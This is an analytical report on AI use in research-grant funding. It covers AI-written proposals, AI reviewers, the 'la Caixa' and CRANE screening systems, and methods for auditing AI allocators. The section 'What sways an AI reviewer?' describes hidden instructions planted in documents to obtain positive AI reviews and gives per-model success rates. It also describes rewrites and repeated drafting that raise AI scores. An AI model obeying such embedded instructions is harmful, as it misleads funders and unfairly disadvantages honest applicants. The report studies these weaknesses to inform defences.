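*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short coding jobs with a price and a written proposal. Before language models, tailoring a proposal more closely to the job, by one standard deviation, improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Programmers who tailored their proposals more were also more likely to complete the job. After AI tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and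 it no longer predicted who would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals revealed nothing about ability. The most able fifth of programmers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. This was partly because employers relied more on price, and able programmers tend to charge more. Funders rarely choose by price and can read applicants' CVs, so they might lose less than employers if proposals stopped revealing ability.

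*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters for freelance jobs, also found that letters became less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or wages. The hiring result fits the simulation, in which the number of hires fell by only 1.5% even though different people got the jobs. However, the simulation predicted 5% lower wages.

In science, the relationship between complex writing and quality may even have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among preprints without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 conference submissions showed the same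 reversal.

These are correlations, and the method of detecting AI help misses people who heavily edit the AI's output. But a reviewer who still takes complex prose as a sign of quality is probably making mistakes. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) warns that funders may go on rewarding polish after it has stopped indicating competence. Losing this signal also has a benefit, because it used to put researchers writing in a second language at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will turn to famous names and institutions instead, which would cancel some of that benefit.

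### AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF

The best evidence on real proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained about 5,700 confidential submissions from two large US universities, 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), including unfunded ones. They also analysed the public abstracts of 131,000 NIH and NSF awards. The data ran from 2021 to 2025.

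Qian and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written or changed. They also measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from those the same agency had funded the previous year. The table compares abstracts with high AI use (75th percentile) to those with low AI use (25th percentile).

| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards, in percentile points | −4 | −5 |
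| Chance of funding | +4 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Papers from funded projects | +5% | No significant difference |

The extra papers at NIH were mostly ordinary. The number of papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year did not increase significantly.

To test whether AI merely makes different ideas sound alike, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the content of the later proposals was more conventional, not just the wording.

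### Did AI cause the difference?

The study compared proposals by the same investigator, so lasting differences in talent or reputation can't explain the results. But investigators may use AI more for some projects than for others, for example by letting it draft a routine proposal and writing a daring one themselves. That would produce the same pattern even if AI had no influence on the ideas. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

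The link between AI use and success at NIH also depends on the method. When Qian and colleagues adjusted only for year, field and the amount requested, the estimate was about a third as large and could easily have been due to chance. Perhaps researchers who use AI heavily have lower success rates for other reasons, which hides the benefit unless each person's proposals are compared with one another. The analysis also seems to count some proposals several times, since it has 5,632 observations from 2023 onwards, but the universities sent NIH only about 4,100 proposals in all five years. If the margins of error don't allow for this, they are too narrow.

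It is also uncertain whether the two agencies differ in how AI-assisted proposals fare, because the NSF sample is smaller and its 95% confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one at NIH. The difference in later publications is clearer, because those data cover all the awards, and Kellogg Insight reports that the agencies still differed when the researchers looked only at biomedical research.

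As far as the researchers know, people judged these proposals, so the study doesn't show how an AI reviewer would treat them. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH's reviewers reward safe projects that will yield several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that template. An AI reviewer that scored AI-written text higher, as those in Liu's experiment did, could add to these applicants' advantage.

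### What sways an AI reviewer?

An automatic rewrite can raise an AI reviewer's score without any new science. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 machine-learning papers and gave both versions to three AI reviewers. The rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale and cost about 25 cents each.

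AI scores often lie close together, so a rise of that size can move a proposal far up the ranking. If scores were as bunched as Gemma 3 27B's in the UK test, an equivalent rise of 0.25 points on its six-point scale would lift an average proposal to about the 80th percentile. Whether grant proposals would gain as much as papers is unknown.

Readability is probably not the main reason the rewrites scored higher, though some may have been easier to read. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers and found that nearly all the models criticised clarity less often than people did. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* tested AI reviewers on six real British proposals and found that they largely missed edits meant to make the proposals less clear.

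Unsupported claims can also lead to better AI reviews. Some of the rewrites in Baumann's experiment added interpretations that the results did not justify. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, describes an experiment in which AI reviewers gave favourable reviews to papers reporting experiments that nobody had run. Reviewers can check even less in a proposal, because most of the work has not been done yet.

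The crudest way to influence an AI reviewer is to hide an instruction in the document that software can read but people can't see. An audit in July 2025 found such instructions in 18 preprints. Li and colleagues tested a hidden request for a positive review on papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. With the request added, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised about two-thirds of them to 8 or more, while GPT-5.4 raised under 2%.

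The threshold of 8 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because GPT-5.4 was a harsher reviewer and had more low scores to raise. But GPT-5.4 raised the score by any amount for only about 10% of the papers, compared with 77% for Gemini. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI's newer models were much harder to sway than its older ones, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, was about as easy to sway as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used one fixed method, so it doesn't show how well the resistant models would do against an applicant who adapted to their defences.

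AI reviewers that resist a hidden instruction don't necessarily report it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one review system detected planted text in only 8 of 50 papers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every application to a standard form before the model reads it and checking for attempted instructions during the conversion. Funders can punish hidden instructions as misconduct, as one large machine-learning conference now does, but many can't easily punish a rewrite because they allow applicants to improve their writing with AI.

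Human reviewers can be persuaded too, and Qian and colleagues cite evidence that promotional language is associated with winning grants. But applicants can't try out drafts on the people who will judge them, whereas they can test a draft on the same AI model or a similar one and keep the changes that raise the score. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, repeatedly revising this way added an average of 1.21 points out of 10 while the data and results stayed the same.

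### A feedback loop

A funder could train an AI reviewer on its past awards. Applicants' writing tools have learned from many of the same texts, so they help applicants produce proposals that resemble past winners. The AI reviewer then favours those proposals for that resemblance, and the new winners become training data for the next round.

Even a mild preference for familiar topics can narrow the range of proposals over several rounds. Suppose research topics lie along a line and follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The AI reviewer cuts a proposal's chances by 12% if its topic is one standard deviation from the centre of past awards, and by 39% if it is two. The winners' topics then have a variance of 0.8. If the next applicants imitate those winners, the variance falls to 0.67 in the second round, 0.57 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth.

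The decline stops if enough applicants don't imitate the winning proposals. If half of each round's proposals come from the original range of topics, the variance among applicants settles at about 0.85. The danger therefore depends on how many researchers keep proposing unfamiliar work, and they have less reason to do so if those proposals keep losing.

There is evidence for only parts of this loop. In the NIH and NSF data, AI-assisted proposals are closer to earlier awards. Baumann and colleagues found that their rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were. But Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet clearly documented the long-term effect of AI-shaped research on later AI systems. Human panels can also create a loop, as in the example of the news systems for a small language. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support worthwhile questions that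 can't yet produce a competitive application, which would help keep new topics coming in.

### Which remedies would work?

Some funders have tried to restrict AI-written applications. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, while NSF only encourages applicants to disclose AI use, according to Times Higher Education. Restrictions are hard to enforce because detectors are unreliable. When a machine-learning conference checked 969 submissions, a detector gave 28% its highest AI score when run on whole documents, but only 13% when run on 100-word passages.

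Other remedies change how funders choose proposals. The table applies some of them to the worked model, in which tailoring cut the gain in merit from 0.70 to 0.57.

| Remedy | Gain in merit over a lottery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Change the AI model, so that half of the tailoring stops working | 0.63 |
| Interview every applicant | 0.81 |
| Lottery among the top 60%, with no tailoring | 0.32 |
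| Lottery among the top 95%, with no tailoring | 0.05 |

Interviews do best because they add new information and AI can't easily answer for an applicant who is in the room. The figure assumes that interview scores are as noisy as written scores and count equally. Some people interview better than they do research. If interviewing skill varied as much as tailoring skill, the gain would be 0.75, still above the original 0.70. But no large funder could interview everyone. The ERC interviews at most 44 applicants per panel, so if AI drew up the shortlist, tailoring would still affect who reached the interview. Interviews also reveal who the applicant is, which may bring back the biases that anonymous review reduces.

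Keeping the model secret makes tailoring harder but does not stop it. In Baumann's experiment, different AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, and the rewrites raised scores from all three models. Tailoring a proposal to one model will therefore often raise its score from another. Changing the model between funding calls has the same weakness. The table's assumption that half of the tailoring would stop working is a guess.

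Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to look for biases, which is why Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish the instructions and model versions they use. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria, which applicants need in order to write a relevant proposal, and show the model and its exact instructions only to independent auditors. Changing the criteria without notice would be unfair to people who had spent weeks addressing the old ones.

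NIH now limits each investigator to six applications a year in response to the volume that AI makes possible, according to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026). A limit stops applicants from submitting dozens of AI-written variations and makes them choose their better ideas. It doesn't make a proposal harder to tailor to an AI reviewer, and applicants may polish each one more. Its main advantage may be that a funder with fewer proposals has less need for an AI reviewer. The same paper suggests asking for a short outline first, but AI can write an outline even more easily than a full proposal.

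UKRI announced its own reforms in September 2026, partly in response to generative AI. Salmon counts eight measures, some of which UKRI had long been preparing. UKRI's limits on applications and its use of applicants as reviewers mainly address the number of proposals. But ten reviewers with different tastes would also be harder to please than one model.

A lottery above a threshold gives applicants less reason to tailor their proposals, but in the model it loses more merit than tailoring does. Even if it ended tailoring completely, a draw among the top 60% would gain 0.32, while a full ranking distorted by tailoring still gains 0.57. The lottery would do better only if the variance from tailoring were above about 15, instead of 2. A lottery may still be worth having for other reasons, such as the time it saves applicants.

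A lottery also needs a threshold that AI can't help nearly everyone pass. If only 5% of applications fail it, as Rees and Wilsdon found for 2025, a draw among the rest gains 0.05, hardly more than a draw among all applicants. The threshold would have to require something harder to produce than good prose, such as preliminary data that someone has checked. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that AI could make such checking much less work.

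## What happened when funders let AI screen out proposals?

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, has used AI since 2023 to remove weak proposals from its biomedical grant competition. It first tried the system on a full year's proposals without acting on the results. Two experts check every proposal the AI marks for removal. CRANE, a network of British cybersecurity researchers, let AI reject half of the proposals in a 2026 call before anyone had read them, and then had to promise to review them all again.

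### How the "la Caixa" system works

The Foundation's programme gives three-year grants of up to €500,000 to single institutions in Spain and Portugal, and up to €1 million to groups of them. It gets 500 to 700 proposals a year and funds about one in 20. About 200 outside reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 teams go on to interviews. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the AI screening that now comes before the outside review. They all work for the Foundation or its suppliers, so their paper is not an independent evaluation.

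The system consists of three small language models designed for biomedical text. The developers train them on the full text of earlier proposals and the reviewers' scores. Each model then sorts new proposals into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class was for scores below 5.54 and the top class for scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial, 216 proposals were put in that class by at least one model, but only 116 by all three.

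The models have no criteria to apply and no information about the applicants. They rely on statistical similarities between a new proposal and old ones, so they may flag a good proposal because it is unusual. The Foundation checked its past decisions for biases, including by gender and geography, and found none. The experts in the trial still worried that the models might penalise people writing in a second language.

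Two experts who have served on the programme's selection committees read each flagged proposal but don't review it in full. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to outside review with the rest.

### What did the trial find?

In the 2022 trial, the Foundation ran the AI system alongside its normal process without letting it affect any decisions. Outside reviewers scored all 546 proposals, so the Foundation could see how the ones the AI system would have removed did in the normal process. Of the 116 flagged proposals, the experts chose to keep 30 and agreed to remove 86.

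In the trial, the experts sent 30 flagged proposals back for full review, but none reached the interviews. The only flagged proposal that won a grant was one that both experts had agreed to remove. It was very different from the projects that usually succeed in the programme, and outside reviewers had disagreed about it because some thought its impact would be too local.

The AI system was still much better than chance at finding proposals that reviewers would turn down. Around 80 of the 546 proposals reached the interviews, so 116 chosen at random would have included about 17 of them. The 116 that the system flagged appear to have included only one. This is good evidence that the models can predict low scores from this programme's reviewers, as the developers trained them to do.

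The trial also gave some indication of how reliable the experts were. The Foundation mixed in 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and the experts would have removed one that later won a grant. Thirteen proposals are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake suggests that rejecting proposals after a quick human reading is also risky. In normal use the experts see only flagged proposals, so they can't remove one that no model flagged.

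### Three rounds compared

The figures for 2025 come from a report in *Nature*, which Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* quotes.

| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by the AI system | 116 (21%) | 98 (20%) | 122 (17%) |
| Rescued by experts | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Share of flagged proposals rescued | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| Removed | 86 (16%), on paper only | 63 (13%) | 76 (11%) |

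Once the system was in use, the experts rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals, so they were not just approving the AI system's recommendations. But none of the 65 proposals rescued in 2022 and 2023 won a grant, whereas 65 average proposals would have won three or four. Of the 35 rescued in 2023, one reached the interviews. It is unclear whether any of the 46 rescued in 2025 were among that year's 34 winners.

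The Foundation might have saved more work with a looser rule that also removed proposals that one or two models had put in the bottom class. In 2023, only one of those proposals reached the interviews, and it did not win.

Since 2023, nobody has been able to count the system's wrongful removals, because outside reviewers never see the removed proposals. In the 2022 trial, one in 86 of the proposals the system marked for removal won a grant. At that rate, the 139 removals in 2023 and 2025 would have included one or two winners, though this is a rough guess based on a single case. That case also contradicts Bouzón-Arnáiz of the Foundation, who told *Nature*, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected."

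Wrongful removals could also affect later rounds. The developers retrain the models every year and expect to use removed proposals as examples of poor ones, although no outside reviewer has scored them. If the system removes a good but unusual proposal, the models may learn to flag others like it. The experts who are supposed to correct the training data are the same people who agreed to the removal.

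### Was it worth the trouble?

The Foundation mainly wants to reduce the work of its reviewers, who had complained of receiving too many immature proposals. If each proposal gets three outside reviews, removing 76 proposals in 2025 saved 228 reviews but required 244 quick checks. If a check takes a quarter as long as a review, the screening saved the equivalent of about 167 reviews, or 8% of what all 714 proposals would have needed.

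The financial saving is also small. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's budget, or roughly €750,000 in 2023. Removing 13% of the proposals could therefore have saved at most about €100,000, before subtracting the cost of the models and the experts. Many experts in the trial doubted the system was worthwhile for a programme this size. The Foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' work helps, and that larger programmes could use the same method. The Foundation estimates that about 30% of the proposals that reach outside review are still immature, so the system misses more immature proposals than it removes.

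The experts suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening, as a cheaper and fairer alternative. The Foundation has ruled this out for now, partly because of those immature proposals. It has also ruled out a lottery after outside review, because it considers the interviews essential. In 2020 interviews moved proposals by an average of 3.79 places in a ranking of 12. Two completely unrelated rankings of n proposals differ on average by

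(n² − 1) / (3n)

places, which is 3.97 for 12 proposals. The reviewers' order for the shortlisted proposals was therefore almost no guide to the order after the interviews. This might mean that interviews reveal something important that reviewers can't see on paper. It might also mean that both rankings are mostly noise, in which case a lottery among the shortlisted teams would do about as well.

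### What went wrong at CRANE?

CRANE has five years of funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, to strengthen British cybersecurity research. In June 2026 it invited its members to apply for grants of up to £50,000 per project, from a total of about £580,000, for projects lasting up to nine months. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to announce the results by 11 September, leaving six weeks for review.

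On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person saw them. CRANE (2026) had warned in its call document that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment". But in the same paragraph it promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions. Elsewhere in the document, it said that the panel would identify unfundable proposals. Applicants could reasonably have concluded that a person would read every proposal. In its webinar slides, CRANE (2026) was even vaguer, saying that it might use AI in evaluation "subject to institutional limitations".

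Neither document names the tool or explains how it would choose which proposals to reject. Human reviewers were to apply seven criteria, including fit to the call, novelty, value for money and whether the plan was realistic. It is unclear which of these the tool used. Even fit to the call, probably the simplest criterion, can be difficult for AI to judge. In the Indian study, a language model that checked only whether proposals suited the call would have rejected more than half of those the committee had chosen.

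Rejecting half of the proposals is also much riskier than rejecting the lowest-scoring few. Suppose the scores from CRANE's tool had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, as Gemma 3 27B's did in the UK test. Rejecting the lowest tenth would then remove about 4.5% of the proposals that reviewers would place in the top fifth, while rejecting the lowest half would remove about 35% of them. A more accurate tool would remove fewer, but when CRANE made its decisions there was little evidence about how accurate any tool would be. Yusuf and colleagues wrote on 21 September, ten days after CRANE's results were due, that nobody had published research on how accurately large language models score contemporary grant proposals.

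Having people check the rejected proposals would have taken fairly little work. The longest proposals were 4,000 words, which most people can read in less than 20 minutes. Having two people read each proposal would have taken about 67 hours for every 100 rejected. CRANE could also have asked applicants to review one another's proposals, since they were all members of the network, although in a small call they would have had more to gain by marking down rivals. The call invited research on several topics, including how to avoid automation bias and keep people in meaningful control of AI.

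### How did CRANE and UKRI respond?

On 5 October, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would redo the review of every proposal, including those that had passed the AI screening. That is fairer than reviewing only the rejected half again, because any reinstated proposal competes with the others for a fixed budget.

The dispute also involved confidentiality. The University of Sheffield lists a Research Professional article headlined "Funder defends data security after 'AI-based triage' row". CRANE's call document had promised that any use of AI would respect the confidentiality of proposals. UKRI, which funds CRANE, bans reviewers from putting applications into generative AI, so applicants may have expected CRANE to treat their proposals similarly.

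UKRI also faced criticism. Its plan for reforming grant assessment does not mention CRANE but is much more cautious, limiting AI at first to the trial on old applications. UKRI also plans to test early rejection by its staff and is working with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland on this. The plan keeps human judgement central to funding decisions, which CRANE's screening did not do for half of its applicants.

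In early December 2026, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call as closed, with no result from the reassessment. The call required projects to end by June 2027, so even a winning project that started in January would have six months instead of nine unless CRANE moved the deadline.

### Comparing the two systems

| | "la Caixa" Foundation | CRANE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past proposals to the same programme and their scores | Not stated in the call document |
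| Share rejected | 11% in 2025 | About half |
| Human check before rejection | Two experts, either of whom can rescue a proposal | None |
| Notice to applicants | The 2024 paper calls for full details in the rules and on the website | AI "may" help with initial assessment |
| Redress | No appeal as of 2024 | No appeal in the call document; full reassessment after protests |
| Evidence beforehand | Trial on 546 proposals | None in the call document |

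CRANE could not easily have copied the Foundation's preparations because it was still in its first phase of funding and did not have years of similar proposals and scores to learn from. The Foundation itself did not extend the system to its innovation programme because it had too few past proposals there, and their structure and criteria varied too much. A general-purpose language model needs no such training data, which makes it attractive to a small funder, but without past proposals and scores the funder has nothing to test it on. CRANE could still have run its tool in the background for one call and compared the results with reviewers' decisions, as the Foundation did in 2022.

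The human check is the most obvious difference, but it is uncertain whether it improves accuracy. In the Foundation's trial, it did not save any proposal that went on to win. It gives applicants some assurance that a person has looked at their work, and it limits the damage if the AI system fails badly, for example by flagging every proposal in one field. Rejecting only a small share of proposals probably protected good ones more than the human check did.

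Rejected applicants had little way to object under either system. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say their major concern is that applicants could not appeal, especially because the experts read flagged proposals only superficially. CRANE's applicants got a more complete remedy than the Foundation's, but only after a public protest. A wrongly rejected applicant elsewhere might never learn that AI was involved.

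The Foundation's later plans include a project to explain the algorithm's decisions, public access to the algorithm, and an AI assistant for writing proposals, according to *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025). The current explanations show which sections of a proposal raise or lower its predicted quality. In one example, the prediction improved when the developers left out the section on ethical and social issues. Public access would help applicants understand a rejection, but it would also let them revise a draft until the models stopped flagging it.

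### Do other funders use AI in this way?

Well-documented cases of AI rejecting proposals on merit are rare. Some American agencies instead use AI to screen applicants for security risks. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the US Transportation Department uses it to look for applicants' links to foreign adversaries. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon turned to AI to vet the professors it funds for ties to China after a watchdog criticised its lack of staff. Experts warned Sternstein that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage unless people made the final judgement. False alarms could also deny funding to strong proposals because of innocent collaborations.

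Funders more often use AI to find reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list such systems at the main funders in China, Canada and Norway, and at the Russian Science Foundation, where software appears to assign reviewers without human intervention. The Russian funder wanted to reduce the influence of panel chairs' personal preferences. Choosing reviewers is less drastic than rejecting a proposal, but it can still decide the outcome, because a single negative review often leads to rejection.

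### Were the rejected proposals really worse?

Neither case shows whether the rejected proposals would have led to worse research. The Foundation's trial compared the AI system with reviewers and interview panels, who may have turned down good projects too. Of the 86 proposals the system would have removed in 2022, only one is known to have won a grant in that round. Its results could eventually be compared with those of other winners, but one project can't show much about the other 85.

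CRANE's reassessment could provide some useful evidence if the network publishes the results. The most informative figure would be how many of the proposals the AI rejected receive grants, provided the new reviewers don't know which ones those were. This would show how often people disagree with the tool. Two groups of people would normally disagree on some proposals too, so CRANE would also need a second group of reviewers to score some of them.

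## How could anyone test whether an AI allocator is any good?

The most obvious way to test an AI allocator is to backtest it by running it on old proposals and checking whether its top choices did well. However, only funded proposals have results, a problem known as selective labels. If the allocator and the original panel both rejected a proposal, nobody knows whether that was a mistake. The standard example comes from the courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up for the hearing.

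### A misleading backtest

Suppose a panel funded five of ten proposals, and an AI allocator would have funded a different five. The last column shows how each project would have turned out if funded, which nobody can observe for F to J, the five the panel did not fund.

| Proposal | Panel | AI allocator | Known result | Result with funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fund | Fund | Success | Success |
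| B | Fund | Fund | Success | Success |
| C | Fund | Reject | Success | Success |
| D | Fund | Reject | Failure | Failure |
| E | Fund | Reject | Failure | Failure |
| F | Reject | Fund | None | Failure |
| G | Reject | Fund | None | Failure |
| H | Reject | Fund | None | Failure |
| I | Reject | Reject | None | Success |
| J | Reject | Reject | None | Success |

Only two of the AI allocator's five choices would have succeeded, compared with three of the panel's five, so the allocator is worse than the panel. It looks excellent in the backtest because both of its choices with known results succeeded. The backtest reveals that it was wrong to reject C, but not that it was also wrong to reject I and J. From the known results alone, the funder can tell only that between two and five of the allocator's choices would have succeeded.

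*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers to this kind of question only if funded and rejected proposals with the same recorded details had equally good prospects on average, and every kind of proposal had some chance of funding. These are strong assumptions, and grant panels violate both. Panels may know things about applicants that the files don't record, and a proposal with poor scores from every reviewer has practically no chance of funding.

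De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail even if the files record everything. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. For grants, that would mean counting unanimously rejected proposals as failures. This might work for the weakest proposals, but it assumes the experts were right. The "la Caixa" Foundation's developers make the same assumption in planning to train their models on proposals that the system removed.

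Some rejected ideas go ahead with other funding. The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* describes a UKRI-funded project that tracks "phoenixes", ideas that missed out on funding and later thrived. These cases can prove that a rejection was a mistake, but not how common such mistakes are, because nobody can see how an idea that never found other funding would have turned out.

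Only a live trial avoids the problem of selective labels. A funder should run cheaper tests first, because an AI allocator that fails them isn't worth a trial.

### Comparison with past decisions

UKRI plans to start with a retrospective trial using its own past decisions, which it announced in September 2026 and describes in *Improving the funding service*. The UK Metascience Unit is involved, and Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that the unit sees its role as building evidence, not setting policy.

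The share of matching decisions is misleading on its own, because any two methods that reject most applications will agree on many of them. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and the funder supports one application in five.

| Who ranks the applications again | Same decision | Original winners chosen again |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random order) | 68% | 20% |
| AI system with a correlation of 0.26 | 72% | 31% |
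| Three new human reviewers | 76% | 40% |

The AI figures use Gemma 3 27B's correlation with UKRI reviewers, and the human figures assume that any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2. An AI system that matched 72% of decisions would therefore be only slightly better than chance, but even new human reviewers would not do much better. To interpret its results, UKRI will need a second set of human reviews for at least some applications.

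If the AI system was trained after the awards were made, its training data may also include the winners, because UKRI publishes details of the projects it funds. UKRI could check for this by testing whether the system does worse on awards made after its training data ended.

UKRI is also funding research into other uses of AI. RoRI's *AI in Funding* mentions projects on AI that rejects proposals early, acts as a reviewer or combines other reviewers' reports. Another project, the Grant Reviewing AI Toolkit, will simulate how such uses would change proposal rankings and reviewers' workload, according to The Open University. Simulations can explore many designs with few resources, but if they use past scores as the standard, they can't show which design picks better research.

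### Does it give the same answer twice?

An AI allocator whose ranking changes every time it runs is partly a lottery. William Thorne and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, repeatedly score six EPSRC computer science proposals and deliberately damaged versions of them. They compared three designs:

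- In the single-pass design, the model read the whole proposal at once, along with the call and the reviewing guidelines.
- In the section-by-section design, it separately reviewed the research plan, the team, the resources and the ethics.
- In the council design, five AI personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, reviewed the proposal and ranked one another's reviews. An AI chair then combined them.

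The table gives the reliability of a single run, which is the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between proposals. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of ten runs. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the funder supports the top fifth of proposals from a single run. It shows how many of those winners a second run would pick again.

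| Design | Reliability of one run | Reliability of ten runs | Winners picked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.14 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Section by section | 0.50 | 0.91 | 44% |
| Council | 0.11 | 0.55 | 24% |

A second lottery draw would pick 20% of the same winners, so one run of the single-pass or council design is hardly more repeatable than drawing lots. The council was also the most expensive design. Reliability would probably be higher in a real call, because proposals there differ more in quality than the ones tested, which were six proposals from one university and damaged copies of them.

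A consistent ranking can still be a bad one.

### Can it find planted flaws?

Deliberately damaged proposals give an auditor a right answer to check against, which past decisions don't. Removing the budget justification from a proposal, for example, makes it worse, whatever reviewers think of the idea.

Thorne and colleagues prepared 42 kinds of damage in six categories. For example, they inflated budgets, shortened timetables, replaced key staff and deleted the expected benefits. Three other AI models then judged whether each review criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence of it. On a sample of 50 verdicts, two of these models agreed with a human judge every time. The table gives the share of flaws found, calculated from the published counts, with a partial mention counting as half.

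| Where the flaw was | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Overall, the AI reviewers found about one flaw in five. They did best on flaws that Thorne and colleagues planted in the call document instead of the proposal, but this is the least convincing result. The researchers suspect that models have read many funding calls and detect when one looks odd. The AI reviewers never caught missing explanations of acronyms, perhaps because language models are good at guessing what an unclear text means. Missing these may not matter much for ranking. It is more serious that even the best design missed seven out of eight problems with the team.

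The section-by-section design may be ahead partly because it is harsher. It scored proposals about 1.2 points lower than the other designs on a six-point scale, and a reviewer who lists enough faults will name some of the planted ones by luck. An auditor should also count how often the AI reviewer makes the same complaint about the undamaged version. The test should compare the AI with human reviewers too, since journal reviewers found fewer than half of the deliberate errors in the experiment on a medical paper. A stronger model might find many more flaws than GPT-OSS-20B did.

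For an AI allocator, the score matters more than the comments. A simple measure is how often the damaged version scores below the original. Suppose a flaw should lower the score by half a point, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7, as they did in the section-by-section design. Scoring each version once would put them in the right order 69% of the time, and averaging ten runs of each would raise that to about 95%.

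Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, wants separate AI indicators for qualities such as novelty and rigour, each validated for its own task, according to Research Agenda. Planted flaws are well suited to testing such indicators. An auditor can damage a proposal's methods and check that the score for rigour falls while the other scores don't change. But spoiling a good proposal is much easier than turning a mediocre idea into a brilliant one. The test therefore shows whether an AI allocator can reject bad proposals, but gives little evidence of whether it can recognise the best ones.

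### Does the applicant's name change the score?

Swapping the applicant's name or university can reveal bias, but only with enough runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between the two versions, the auditor needs

pairs of runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual ones for 5% significance and 80% power. With s at 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 770 pairs of runs, such as ten runs of each version of 77 proposals. If the effect of a name varies a lot from one proposal to another, the auditor needs more proposals, not just more runs. A tenth of a point can matter. If scores were as bunched as Gemma 3 27B's in the UK test, it would lift an average proposal to about the 63rd percentile.

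When the auditor changes an applicant's name, the new name must also appear in the CV and the applicant's citations of their own work. If the AI allocator can search the web, it will find publications by a real applicant and none by an invented one, so both versions of the proposal should use invented names. When the auditor swaps universities, both versions should list the same equipment. Otherwise a lower score might reflect a reasonable guess about the laboratory's equipment.

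Passing this test doesn't mean that the ranking is good. An AI allocator that drew lots would pass it.

### How would a live trial work?

In a live trial, the funder awards real money based on the AI ranking and waits for the research to be done. A trial with 3,900 applications, about a quarter of the number UKRI receives in a year, might work as follows.

1. Staff check eligibility. A computer then assigns half of the applications at random to the AI allocator and half to human review. Applicants know about the trial but not which half they are in.
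2. Each half has money for 390 awards, enough for one application in five. The AI allocator ranks one half and a panel ranks the other.
3. In each half, the top 312 applications win outright. The next 156 enter a lottery for the remaining 78 awards.
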